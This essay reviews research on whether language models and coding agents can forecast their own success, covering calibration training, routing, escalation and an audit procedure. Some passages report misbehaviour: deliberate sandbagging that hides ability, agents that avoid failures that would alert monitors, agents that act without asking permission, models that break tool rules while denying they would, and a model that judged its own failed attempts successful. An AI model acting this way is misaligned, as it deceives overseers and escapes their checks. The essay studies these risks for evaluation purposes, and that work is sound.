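More specific questions can produce better results. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. One measured broad personality traits, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other asked about attitudes and intentions for one task, with statements such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

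Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks under 54 combinations of settings, including temperature and system prompt. A positive correlation means a model did more of something under settings where its answers indicated a stronger intention to do it. The broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
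|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the implicit-bias task, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.40 when both came in the same conversation, about as high as in studies of people. But when the task came in a new conversation, most models' self-reports stopped predicting behaviour. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

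For social pressure, the models' stated intentions were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (0.59), while their behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in the conversation influenced what the models did next, so the self-reports partly shaped the behaviour they appeared to predict. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link with behaviour for any of the nine models that had lost it.

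The honesty result, which concerns how models report confidence, is the best evidence here that they can describe a lasting tendency. Even the implicit-bias result could help an outsider predict behavior, because there was a stable relationship in which models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more stereotyping.

These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because the two studies measured different things. Llama 3.3 70B's stated intentions and behaviour may change together when the settings change, even if the model can't predict which subjects it gives in on most. Kocielnik and colleagues also didn't compare the models with an outside predictor. Someone who read the different system prompts might have foreseen the same changes in behaviour.

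The same-conversation results probably don't apply to the engineer's forecast either. A model that has just said it intends to resist pressure can act on that intention, but her agent can't make a repair work by predicting that it will.

### Models' estimates of their own ability

A model's general picture of itself can also be out of date. Variengien found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capability, and also asked leading models which model they were. Without a system prompt to tell them, they could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or whether they were a small or large model. An agent that doesn't know which model it is can't look up its own test results, even if they are online.

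The capability question used Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models placed themselves too low on it. Their estimates changed only slightly after they tested themselves, and most of that change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date, rather than from their test results.

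In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Nie (2026) found similar underestimation when testing models on dated financial facts, such as month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It correctly answered 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Guessing would have been correct about 27% of the time.

GPT-5's claims were still informative. If these figures all describe the same set of facts, GPT-5 was right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know, and its claims would have an AUROC of about 0.75 despite being far too pessimistic. However, Nie also found that telling models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to know the outcome but left their accuracy the same, so these claims can change a great deal without any change in what the model knows.

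Variengien suggests that models base their descriptions of themselves on text about earlier AI systems. Most of a model's training text dates from before the model existed, so it describes weaker predecessors. Developers then train the model on millions of difficult tasks, but it seems to retain no record of its results. This would explain why a large and a small model give similar estimates, and why a model changes its estimate more when given its approximate release date than when it tests itself.

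Blandfort and Pawar reach a similar explanation from different evidence. On the discrimination evaluation, the smaller models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another but only 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. For exam performance, the figures were 0.38 and 0.12. When asked about themselves, the models seem to describe a shared picture of what AI assistants are like.

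But old text doesn't explain the overconfidence that coding agents show about particular tasks, or the flat denials on PropensityBench, which look more like the result of training models to refuse harmful requests. Training models to sound modest could also produce low estimates that hardly vary between models. To tell these explanations apart, developers could add accurate descriptions of a model's abilities to its training text, keep the rest of its training the same, and check whether its estimates improve.

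## Can experience or training teach a model to forecast itself?

Developers usually reward reasoning models for right answers and not for accurate confidence, as Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Models might predict their own performance better if they got feedback on their predictions.

Feedback could improve an agent's forecasts in three ways. The engineer's agent forecasts a 70% chance of success on average but succeeds 35% of the time, so it could learn to correct its overall confidence by halving its percentages, but she can make the same correction from its record. It could also learn to rank tasks better by how likely it is to succeed, which would help her choose what to hand over, although an outsider might be able to produce the same ranking. Finally, it could learn to use information that outsiders lack, which is the only one of the three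 improvements that would let her learn something from its forecasts that she couldn't learn elsewhere.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from experience within one conversation. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, to write short Python functions. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The model saw the result and its total profit before the next offer. If it declined, it never found out whether it would have succeeded.

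To build the contracts, the researchers found 271 tasks that every model in their original set solved and 193 that they all failed. They arranged these in all 512 possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would therefore break even on average. A model that accepted all the tasks it could do and declined the rest would earn 50 cents per contract.

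The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more often, and their profits rose. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal share. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, although the instructions said a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

Profits rose much more than AUROC, which improved only slightly for most models and fell for several small ones. This is possible because profit also depends on where a model sets its cut-off for accepting:

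expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose a model forecasts 90% for 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% for the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70. With these same forecasts, it earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, but ½ × (0.70 − 0.30), or 20 cents per contract, if it accepts only those it rates at 90%.

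Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices made sense given their forecasts. Someone who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The models used fairly consistent cut-offs above 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. Their choices were approximately rational for a cautious decision-maker who believed the forecasts. The models still earned less than they could have because their forecasts were too high.

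The high cut-offs might reflect caution, but a model that had learned to treat its own percentages as too high would make the same choices. In either case, if many forecasts are just above the cut-off, lowering them by a few points makes the model decline many more contracts. This helps explain how Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate could fall so far while its stated confidence fell only a little.

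The experiment can't show whether the models had private self-knowledge. On each task, the original models had either all succeeded or all failed, so anyone who knew one model's result could predict the others' perfectly. The engineer also sees the same successes and failures as her agent. If it keeps failing at tasks it gives an 80% chance of success, she can raise the cut-off herself.

### Learning from thousands of graded answers

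A model can't learn much from eight earlier results about which tasks it finds hard. Yax and colleagues trained their ten open models on far more examples, roughly 10,000 science questions or 100,000 medical or arithmetic questions. Each model learned to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the right option. As with P(IK), the prediction came from an added numerical output.

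After training, the correlation between forecasts and accuracy on test questions rose from an average of 0.04 to 0.73. The untrained models stated their forecasts in words, as percentages, so some of the improvement may come from the change of format.

Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained forecasts were measuring. They compared them with the models' accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option:

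consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of options, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. Consistency is therefore 0 for a model that chooses at random and 1 for a model that always chooses the same option, whether or not that option is right.

The table shows three ways a model might answer a question with four options. In the first two rows, the model splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other options.

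| Probability given to the options | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option | 0.82 | 95% |
| 95% on one wrong option | 0.82 | 2% |
| 25% on each option | 0 | 25% |

A forecast that depends only on consistency would be equally high in the first two cases. The trained models often made this mistake in medicine. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on medical questions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It never forecast less than 25%, the success rate of random guessing, even though on many questions it almost never chose the right option. On arithmetic, its forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

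Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. They always tested models on categories withheld from training. In medicine, these were separate subjects, such as ophthalmology. In arithmetic, the withheld category was multiplication by a one-digit number, but the models had trained on harder multiplications and on addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the forecasts tracked consistency again.

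The models' forecasts began to track consistency early in training. In science and medicine, they later came to match accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but the match didn't carry over to new subjects.

A model can base a forecast on how consistently it answers any question, but it sees the correct answers only in training. If coding agents learn in the same way, an agent trained on graded login repairs could learn that it often makes a particular mistake in them. But its forecast for an unfamiliar payment system might reflect only how strongly it favours one approach.

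### Rewards for accurate confidence

Yax and colleagues trained models only to forecast. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, can train a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

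reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

Using the logarithmic score as the penalty could encourage wrong answers. It is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

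Rewarding only accurate self-reports creates the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models a question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in another. A right answer earned 2 points if the model said it knew and 1 if it said it didn't. A wrong answer earned 1 point if the model said it didn't know and 0 if it said it did. Under this scoring, a model never gains by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

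Damani and colleagues tested their reward on factual questions that require several pieces of evidence. Their model's accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% for a model trained with the usual reward. Its calibration error was lower (0.03 compared with 0.37), and its AUROC was higher (0.69 compared with 0.50).

Most of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence. The new model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by always stating its own success rate. An outsider could also have ranked the ordinary model's answers without asking for its confidence, by using the average probability the model gave to the words of each answer. That ranking had an AUROC of 0.72.

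On six other sets of questions, the trained model's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a separate classifier. The classifier judged the ordinary model's answers and didn't write out an analysis first, so the gap may not reflect an advantage for self-prediction. The trained model also stated its confidence after answering, so it wasn't forecasting its own performance. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward and also draws on the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

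*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "capability calibration" to mean that a model's confidence matches its success rate over many attempts, as a self-forecast should. Such confidence can also predict whether at least one of several attempts will succeed. If the engineer's agent has a 35% chance of fixing a bug on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. She couldn't calculate that from knowing only whether one particular attempt worked.

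Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, directly rewarded models for accurately forecasting their own success rates. The models attempted each maths problem 16 times and, in response to a separate prompt, predicted what share of the attempts would be right. A prediction that was off by 15 percentage points earned half the full forecasting reward. Under ordinary training, a model kept predicting success rates above 80% when the true rate was much lower. With the forecasting reward, its average forecast fell sharply and then matched its success rate.

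The models also became better at mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% on six sets of problems, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training. The researchers also rewarded it for predicting the length of its solutions and the concepts they would use, so the improvement may not come entirely from forecasting success. In a faster version, they skipped problems that the model predicted it would always or never solve, and used its predictions to stop attempts that ran too long. This version reached the same accuracy as ordinary training 1.28 times as fast.

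A matching average still doesn't show that a model can tell which problems it will fail. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question, though it didn't reward predictions. The model predicted success or failure after acting but before receiving feedback, and examples where its prediction was wrong counted double in training. Late in training on science questions, 24% of its predicted successes were failures, compared with 34% without the extra weight. But the model rarely predicted failure at any stage, so this share probably fell mainly because it answered more training questions correctly.

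Weighting mistaken predictions too heavily made the model too pessimistic. In a task with a simulated user, counting them three times reduced failures among predicted successes to 2.5%, but the model predicted failure almost every time. Its predictions were right 84.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% when mistaken predictions counted double.

### Training agents on how their attempts end

An agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. With each action, the agent stated its chance of eventually completing the task. After the attempt ended, the agent received a reward for each estimate based on its squared distance from the outcome.

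An outsider can predict the outcomes well just by counting steps. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones take 50. If we pick a random step from each kind of attempt, then in 80% of cases the one from the failed attempt will come after step 10. In the other 20%, either step is equally likely to come first. Estimates of the chance of success that fall with every step would therefore have an AUROC of 0.90, without using any information about the task or the agent.

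In the study, counting steps gave a higher AUROC than the agent's own confidence, both before and after training. Counting steps scored 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts. The agent's confidence scored 0.74 before training and between 0.74 and 0.80 afterwards, depending on the version of the reward.

The paper therefore also looks at the first few steps alone, where a step count is almost useless. It separates two abilities that the overall AUROC combines: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The table gives AUROCs, with a range across the four versions of the reward.

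| Comparison | Untrained agent | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Training mainly helped the agent rank tasks earlier. In a separate check with random word choice switched off, the untrained agent gave a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. It began to distinguish between tasks only after the game had responded to its actions. The trained agents could distinguish between them at the first step, when they had chosen an action but hadn't seen its result. That is close to a self-forecast, and it is the improvement that would matter most to the engineer, who wants a warning before the work begins.

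The agents did not become reliably better at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. On TextWorld, another text game, training raised the AUROC for these predictions only from 0.48 to 0.51 over the first three steps. A control agent that received no reward for accurate confidence scored 0.52.

Including a confidence reward in training seems to matter more than the reward's exact formula. In a test on recorded attempts at online shopping, training with each of six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training on the task alone gave 0.56.

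These results show that training can correct an agent's level of confidence and improve its early ranking of tasks, but not that the ranking relies on information only the agent has. The paper compares the agent with step counts, output length and measures of uncertainty in its word choices, but not with an assessor given the task description and the agent's past results. Such an assessor might have learned to rank the tasks just as well.

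### Self-knowledge or a record in the weights?

Yax and colleagues compare the two signals in their study to first-person and third-person knowledge. The first-person signal is consistency, because a forecast that tracks it uses a property of the model's own state. The third-person signal is accuracy on familiar topics, which the model has learned from past results, as an outside observer could. For example, if a model learns from 100,000 graded arithmetic problems that it is bad at long multiplication, training has stored its track record in its weights, and anyone who saw the same grades could know the same thing.

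A stored record can still be useful to customers, who may have no access to the model's training results, because the model's forecasts could convey some of what those results show. But the developer has the results and could build an assessor from them. Xiao and colleagues found that other models learned about equally well from the same graded answers, which suggests that much of what this training teaches is public.

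Consistency looks more like self-knowledge, but an outsider can estimate it by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Yax and colleagues also didn't train a second model to predict the first one's consistency, so we don't know how much of this signal another model could infer from the question.

Park and colleagues provide better evidence that training can help a model report private information about itself. They taught a small Qwen model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. They then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report what it knew. Because the events were invented, an outsider couldn't use their fame or other models' results to judge which answers this model had learned.

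The model answered about half of the questions correctly, and its reports became better at distinguishing those from the rest. The researchers' measure of this discrimination, d′, rose from 0.20 to 0.65. For example, a model would score 0.20 if it claimed to know 54% of the facts it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, and 0.65 if these shares were about 63% and 37%.

The improvement is real, but many mistakes remain. The model may have recognized the wording of questions from its training without checking whether it could recall the answers. Such recognition would still draw on information that another model lacked, although the researchers had it in their list of training questions.

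Training a model to forecast its own abilities can also change those abilities, just as fine-tuning on behavioural records changed the models' bias towards saying yes. Yax and colleagues avoided this by always using the original model's answers as the target. But their training left the forecasting copy unable to answer questions, so it was effectively an assessor that started from the same weights.

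In the other studies, the same model learned both to do the task and to judge its own success. One of Park and colleagues' models improved from 36% to 51% accuracy on trivia, and the TextWorld agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%. The forecasts can adjust to these improvements if every round of training uses new results.

The stored record stops changing when training stops. If the engineer then gives her agent better tools, its forecasts may still reflect what it could do without them. She can discard outdated results from her own records, but she can't easily remove them from the agent's weights. A signal such as consistency depends on how the agent would respond now, so it would change with the agent, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

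## How far should a model's forecast about itself be trusted?

The engineer has her agent's record and its forecast for one bug, and she needs a single estimate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of success = odds from the record × (share of successes that followed this forecast / share of failures that followed it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose Model D has completed half of its past tasks, so the odds from its record are 1:1. It predicted success before 90% of its successes, but also before 80% of its failures. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a prediction of success raises the estimated chance of success only from 50% to 53%. Model E has the same record and also predicted success before 90% of its successes, but before only 30% of its failures. Its ratio is 3, so the same prediction raises the estimate to 75%.

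| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I will succeed" before successes | 90% | 90% |
| Said "I will succeed" before failures | 80% | 30% |
| Estimate after "I will succeed" | 53% | 75% |
| Estimate after "I will fail" | 33% | 12.5% |
| Share of tasks with a warning of failure | 15% | 40% |

An owner who remembers only the times her agent was confident and right can't tell which of these models she has. She also needs to know how often it was confident before it failed, which takes a fair number of failures to estimate. If it was confident before 6 of 20 failures, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 52%. The estimated chance of success after the agent says "I will succeed" could then be anywhere from 63% to 86%.

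The ratio must also come from tasks grouped together in the record, or the same information will count twice. Model A from the earlier example forecasts 80% for every small fix and 30% for every larger change, which match its success rates on record. Across all its tasks, the 80% forecast is 3.3 times as common before successes as before failures. An owner who starts from the 80% record for small fixes and multiplies the odds by 3.3 will expect 93% of them to work. Among small fixes alone, the ratio is 1 because Model A makes the same forecast for all of them, so the right estimate is still 80%.

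### Handing a task to an agent

A better estimate is useful only if it could change what the owner does. Suppose a successful repair saves the engineer two hours and a failed one wastes an hour of her time on checking. Handing over a bug then saves her time on average if its chance of success is above one in three. Her agent's 35% record is barely above that, so handing over every bug saves her about 3 minutes per bug. If she handed over only the bugs the agent expected to fix, she would save about 7 minutes per bug with forecasts like Model D's and 26 minutes with forecasts like Model E's.

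The track record is enough when a model's warning wouldn't change the decision. If the agent completed 80% of its tasks, for example, neither model's warnings would matter. Even after Model E predicted failure, the estimate would be 36%, and she should still hand over the bug.

The record should cover the same kind of work as the new task. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) describes a system in which agents choose one another for tasks. Instead of giving each agent one overall skill score, the system keeps a separate record for each context and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated success rate. Suppose one agent has completed 8 of 10 database tasks and another 70 of 100. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely and set the penalty at one standard deviation, they score 0.63 and 0.65, so the agent with the longer record gets the job. In tests that included software repairs,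 using a single skill score led to substantial misdelegation.

Asking the agent for a forecast is most likely to add information when the agent has a short track record in that context. Until the engineer can estimate the ratio, she should use the forecasts only to choose which bugs to give the agent first.

### Sending a task to a stronger model

An agent's forecast that it will fail doesn't show that a stronger model would succeed. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) gave school maths problems to two of Google's Gemma 3 models, one about twelve times as large as the other. Disagreement among ten answers from the small model predicted its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87. It was less good at predicting when passing the problem to the large model would help, because the small model was wrong and the large one right. The AUROC for those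 cases was 0.73, and only 0.65 on a second sample of problems. Both models tend to solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest, so passing a problem on mostly helps when it is of medium difficulty.

Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier got a similar result on computer-generated arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. But a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each question scored 0.84 and 0.83, so the ten answers had given them no information they couldn't get from the question itself. On the school problems, the number of steps in the official solution scored only 0.65, so there the disagreement among the answers did reflect more than difficulty.

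Their signal was also expensive. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 12 from the large one, sampling ten small-model answers per problem and escalating 56% of problems to the large model costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or about 16.7 units per problem. Using the large model for every problem costs 12. Five samples worked about as well as ten and brought the cost below 12.

A model can forecast its own success in one short reply. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such forecasts can be used to decide when to spend more computation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted 4,181 competition maths problems in four ways: directly, with repeated self-correction, as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and as a larger group of agents that debated the answer. Before a direct attempt,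 the model forecast its chance of success. It answered directly if the forecast was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. The table gives results on 423 held-out problems. The router in the second row is the same model, asked to pick the method that would work with the least computation.

| Policy | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt on every problem | 56.3% | 18,200 |
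| Model as router | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Self-forecast decides | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Self-correction on every problem | 78.5% | 47,600 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the self-forecast policy solved at least as many problems as the router with far fewer tokens. The last row, a harder comparison, shows that using self-correction on every problem solved slightly more problems with 6% more tokens. A policy that ignored the forecasts and used self-correction on a random 91% of problems would have used as many tokens as the self-forecast policy and solved about 76.5% of all problems. The forecasts therefore contributed about 1.5 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error.

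The forecasts did rank the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.859. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.743 and 0.768 when they forecast gpt-oss-120b's success on the same test. As evidence of private self-knowledge, this comparison has several weaknesses. Only 329 of gpt-oss-120b's 423 forecasts were usable, while the other two models gave forecasts for every problem. In 72 cases gpt-oss-120b reached its length limit before it gave a number, apparently because it had started to solve the problem, and it may have partly solved other problems before forecasting too. The 329 problems were slightly easier to rank (the published difficulty level scored 0.773 on them and 0.756 on the full set), but not by enough to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues also didn't check whether gpt-oss-120b would have been the best predictor of Llama's and Gemma's results as well. When Xiao and colleagues ran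 their comparison in both directions, almost no advantage was left.

A ratio measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. When gpt-oss-120b judged its own finished answers, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on competition maths but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two sets of biology questions. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.86 on the first biology set, so it is possible to judge answers to those questions.

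Low forecasts were also a poor guide to which kind of help to choose. Among the 29 problems where gpt-oss-120b gave itself less than a 20% chance, the cheapest method that worked was self-correction for 28%, the three-role team for 24%, the direct attempt for 14% and the debating group for 10%. No method worked for the remaining 24%.

An outside predictor is enough for this decision when its owner has thousands of graded results on similar questions. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained one on the activations of open models as they read each question. In one comparison, the activations of a single open model, Qwen3.5-122B, gave the best predictions for all eleven target models, including closed ones such as GPT-5. The AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. Another model's activations often predicted a target's success as well as the target's own did. At its best, the router,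 which picks a model for each question, made up 46% of the gap between the strongest single model and a perfect choice every time, and it cost 74% less than the most expensive model. But the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so these figures don't apply to unfamiliar work.

Without such data, there is more reason to use the model's own confidence, but it works best in the models that least need help. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) studied fast models that judge which of two answers is better and pass uncertain cases to a slower judge. This worked well when the fast model was strong and well calibrated, but a weak one had to send most cases to the slower judge. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which trained probes and the probabilities a model assigned to its own words were better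 than its stated confidence for deciding when to escalate.

### Asking a person

False alarms are a bigger problem when the help comes from a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions compete for one person's attention, and treats interrupting her, her answer and the wait as separate burdens. With Model E, 40% of tasks would produce a warning, and one in eight of those warnings would be about a task the model could have done. A person might be able to handle warnings at that rate from one agent but not from twenty.

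An agent can also fail to ask for help. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested whether doubt makes models seek help on the right questions. The researchers stopped a model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and then let it answer or call a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, requests for help were typically about 21 percentage points higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For two larger commercial models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

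The change did little to direct help where the models needed it. Typically, 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model asked for help with a question it had got wrong alone or answered one it had got right. Changing decisions at random would have lowered that share by only 2 points. Without any inserted sentence, the models asked for help about 6 points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so they had some useful information but made little use of it.

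Even when the prompt offered an expert that was free and always right, the models answered between 19% and 96% of questions themselves, depending mostly on the question set. Saxena and Upadhyay conclude that a model that relies on itself this much, and is overconfident when it does, shouldn't be the only one to decide when it gets help. The engineer could let her agent ask for help at any time, but also route to herself every bug of a type on which its record is poor.

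### Taking a model's word about untested behaviour

An owner who has no record of the behaviour that worries her may ask the model what it would do. By Bayes' rule, the answer is uninformative if a model that would misbehave is just as likely to give it as one that wouldn't. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of forbidden tools, the three entries that kept the rule and the nine that broke it all gave the same denial, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An owner who knew only these results should give a similar model a 25% chance of keeping the rule, both before and after it says "I would never do that".

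A model's admission that it would break the rule could be much more informative than a denial, if models that would follow the rule rarely say they would break it. Nobody can estimate how much more informative from this test, because no model made such an admission.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model or, if that isn't available, asking about AI agents in general, which gives less biased answers. Models also answered more accurately when asked which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour than when asked for its rate. The average correlation with what the models did was 0.22 for comparisons and 0.04 for rates. Observing a model in invented scenarios similar to the real test is not always a good substitute for that test. It took more resources and the correlation averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 on a set of scenarios about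 agents that turn against their employers.

A model's judgment of a described action can also differ from what it does when it has the tools. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models everyday tasks such as tidying a downloads folder. All ten asked the user's permission less often when they carried out the tasks than they recommended asking when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often a model chose to go ahead, by as much as 52.5 points.

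But three of these models followed permission rules almost perfectly when the rules were written out. So an owner who wants to prevent permanent deletion would do better to forbid it in the instructions, and block it in software where possible, than to ask the agent whether it would check with her first.

### When the model can influence the result

A model can affect the results it forecasts, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that it reflects the model's full ability. Suppose a model can complete 90 of 100 tasks but deliberately underperforms. With full certainty, it forecasts failure on the 10 tasks it can't do and on 40 that it can, and success on the other 50. It then performs exactly as forecast. Its forecasts have a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1, but they understate the number of tasks it can complete by 40. The scores show only that the forecasts predict what the model will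 do under those conditions.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, needs self-knowledge to hit a particular score. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence would make it miss its target. For example, a model that can solve 50% of tasks but believes it can solve 80% might aim for a score of 40% by failing half of the tasks it thinks it can solve. It would score only 25%. Barkan and colleagues expected the models they tested in 2025 to undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice, but better self-forecasts would remove that sign of sandbagging.

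Outside forecasts offer some protection. If a model fails tasks that weaker models complete, and correctly forecasts those failures, its owner has a reason to investigate. She could change what the model stands to gain or lose from a good result and see whether its performance changes. But a real, unusual weakness would at first produce the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar also found that changing the incentives in their own study couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

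Accurate self-forecasts can also help someone who wants to misuse an agent. An agent that foresees failure can choose not to make an attempt that would alert the people watching. Suppose only two of ten forbidden actions would work and any failure would raise an alarm. An agent that picks one at random gets caught 80% of the time, while one that knows which two would work never does. Barkan and colleagues therefore suggest testing models' forecasts on dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones. Monitoring that relies on failed attempts will get weaker as agents' self-forecasts improve.

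### An audit

An owner can find out what her agent's forecasts are worth with a fairly simple procedure.

1. Before each attempt, ask for the forecast in a separate conversation, always with the same wording. Save it with the date, the model version and the list of tools. Decide in advance how to treat missing answers, which made up 22% of the total in Yang and colleagues' test.
2. For the same tasks, save the best forecast available from the records and a forecast from another capable model that sees the same task description and the same record.
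3. Let the agent attempt all the tasks, or at least a random sample of those it expects to fail. If it attempts only the tasks it is confident about, nobody will learn whether its warnings were right.
4. Have automatic tests, or a person who hasn't seen the forecasts, decide whether each attempt succeeded. The agent shouldn't mark its own work. On the task that Qwen3.5-9B solved only once in 32 attempts, Suvarna and colleagues found that it judged 31 of those attempts successful.
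5. Use the earlier tasks to work out how to combine the forecasts, and the later ones to measure the error with the record alone, with the other model's forecast added, and with the agent's own forecast added as well.

If the agent's forecast reduces the error in the last step, she should use it, even if she can't say where the information comes from. If the other model's forecast works equally well, she can use the cheaper one.

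A small audit of a model's forecasts can mislead. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, which used 100 tasks, the confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.25 wide, and halving that width would take about 400 tasks. A team that fixes a few bugs a week won't reach 400 before its agent changes, so it should pool results with other teams that use the same agent or rely mainly on the agent's track record.

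She should repeat the audit after every model update and major change of tools. An update can change the agent's success rate, its forecasts or the relation between them, and any of these changes makes the old ratio unreliable. While new results come in, she can move the old ratio towards 1. For example, she might replace Model E's ratio of 3 with its square root, about 1.7. If the agent's past success rate is 50%, a forecast of "I will succeed" would then raise her estimate to 63% instead of 75%.
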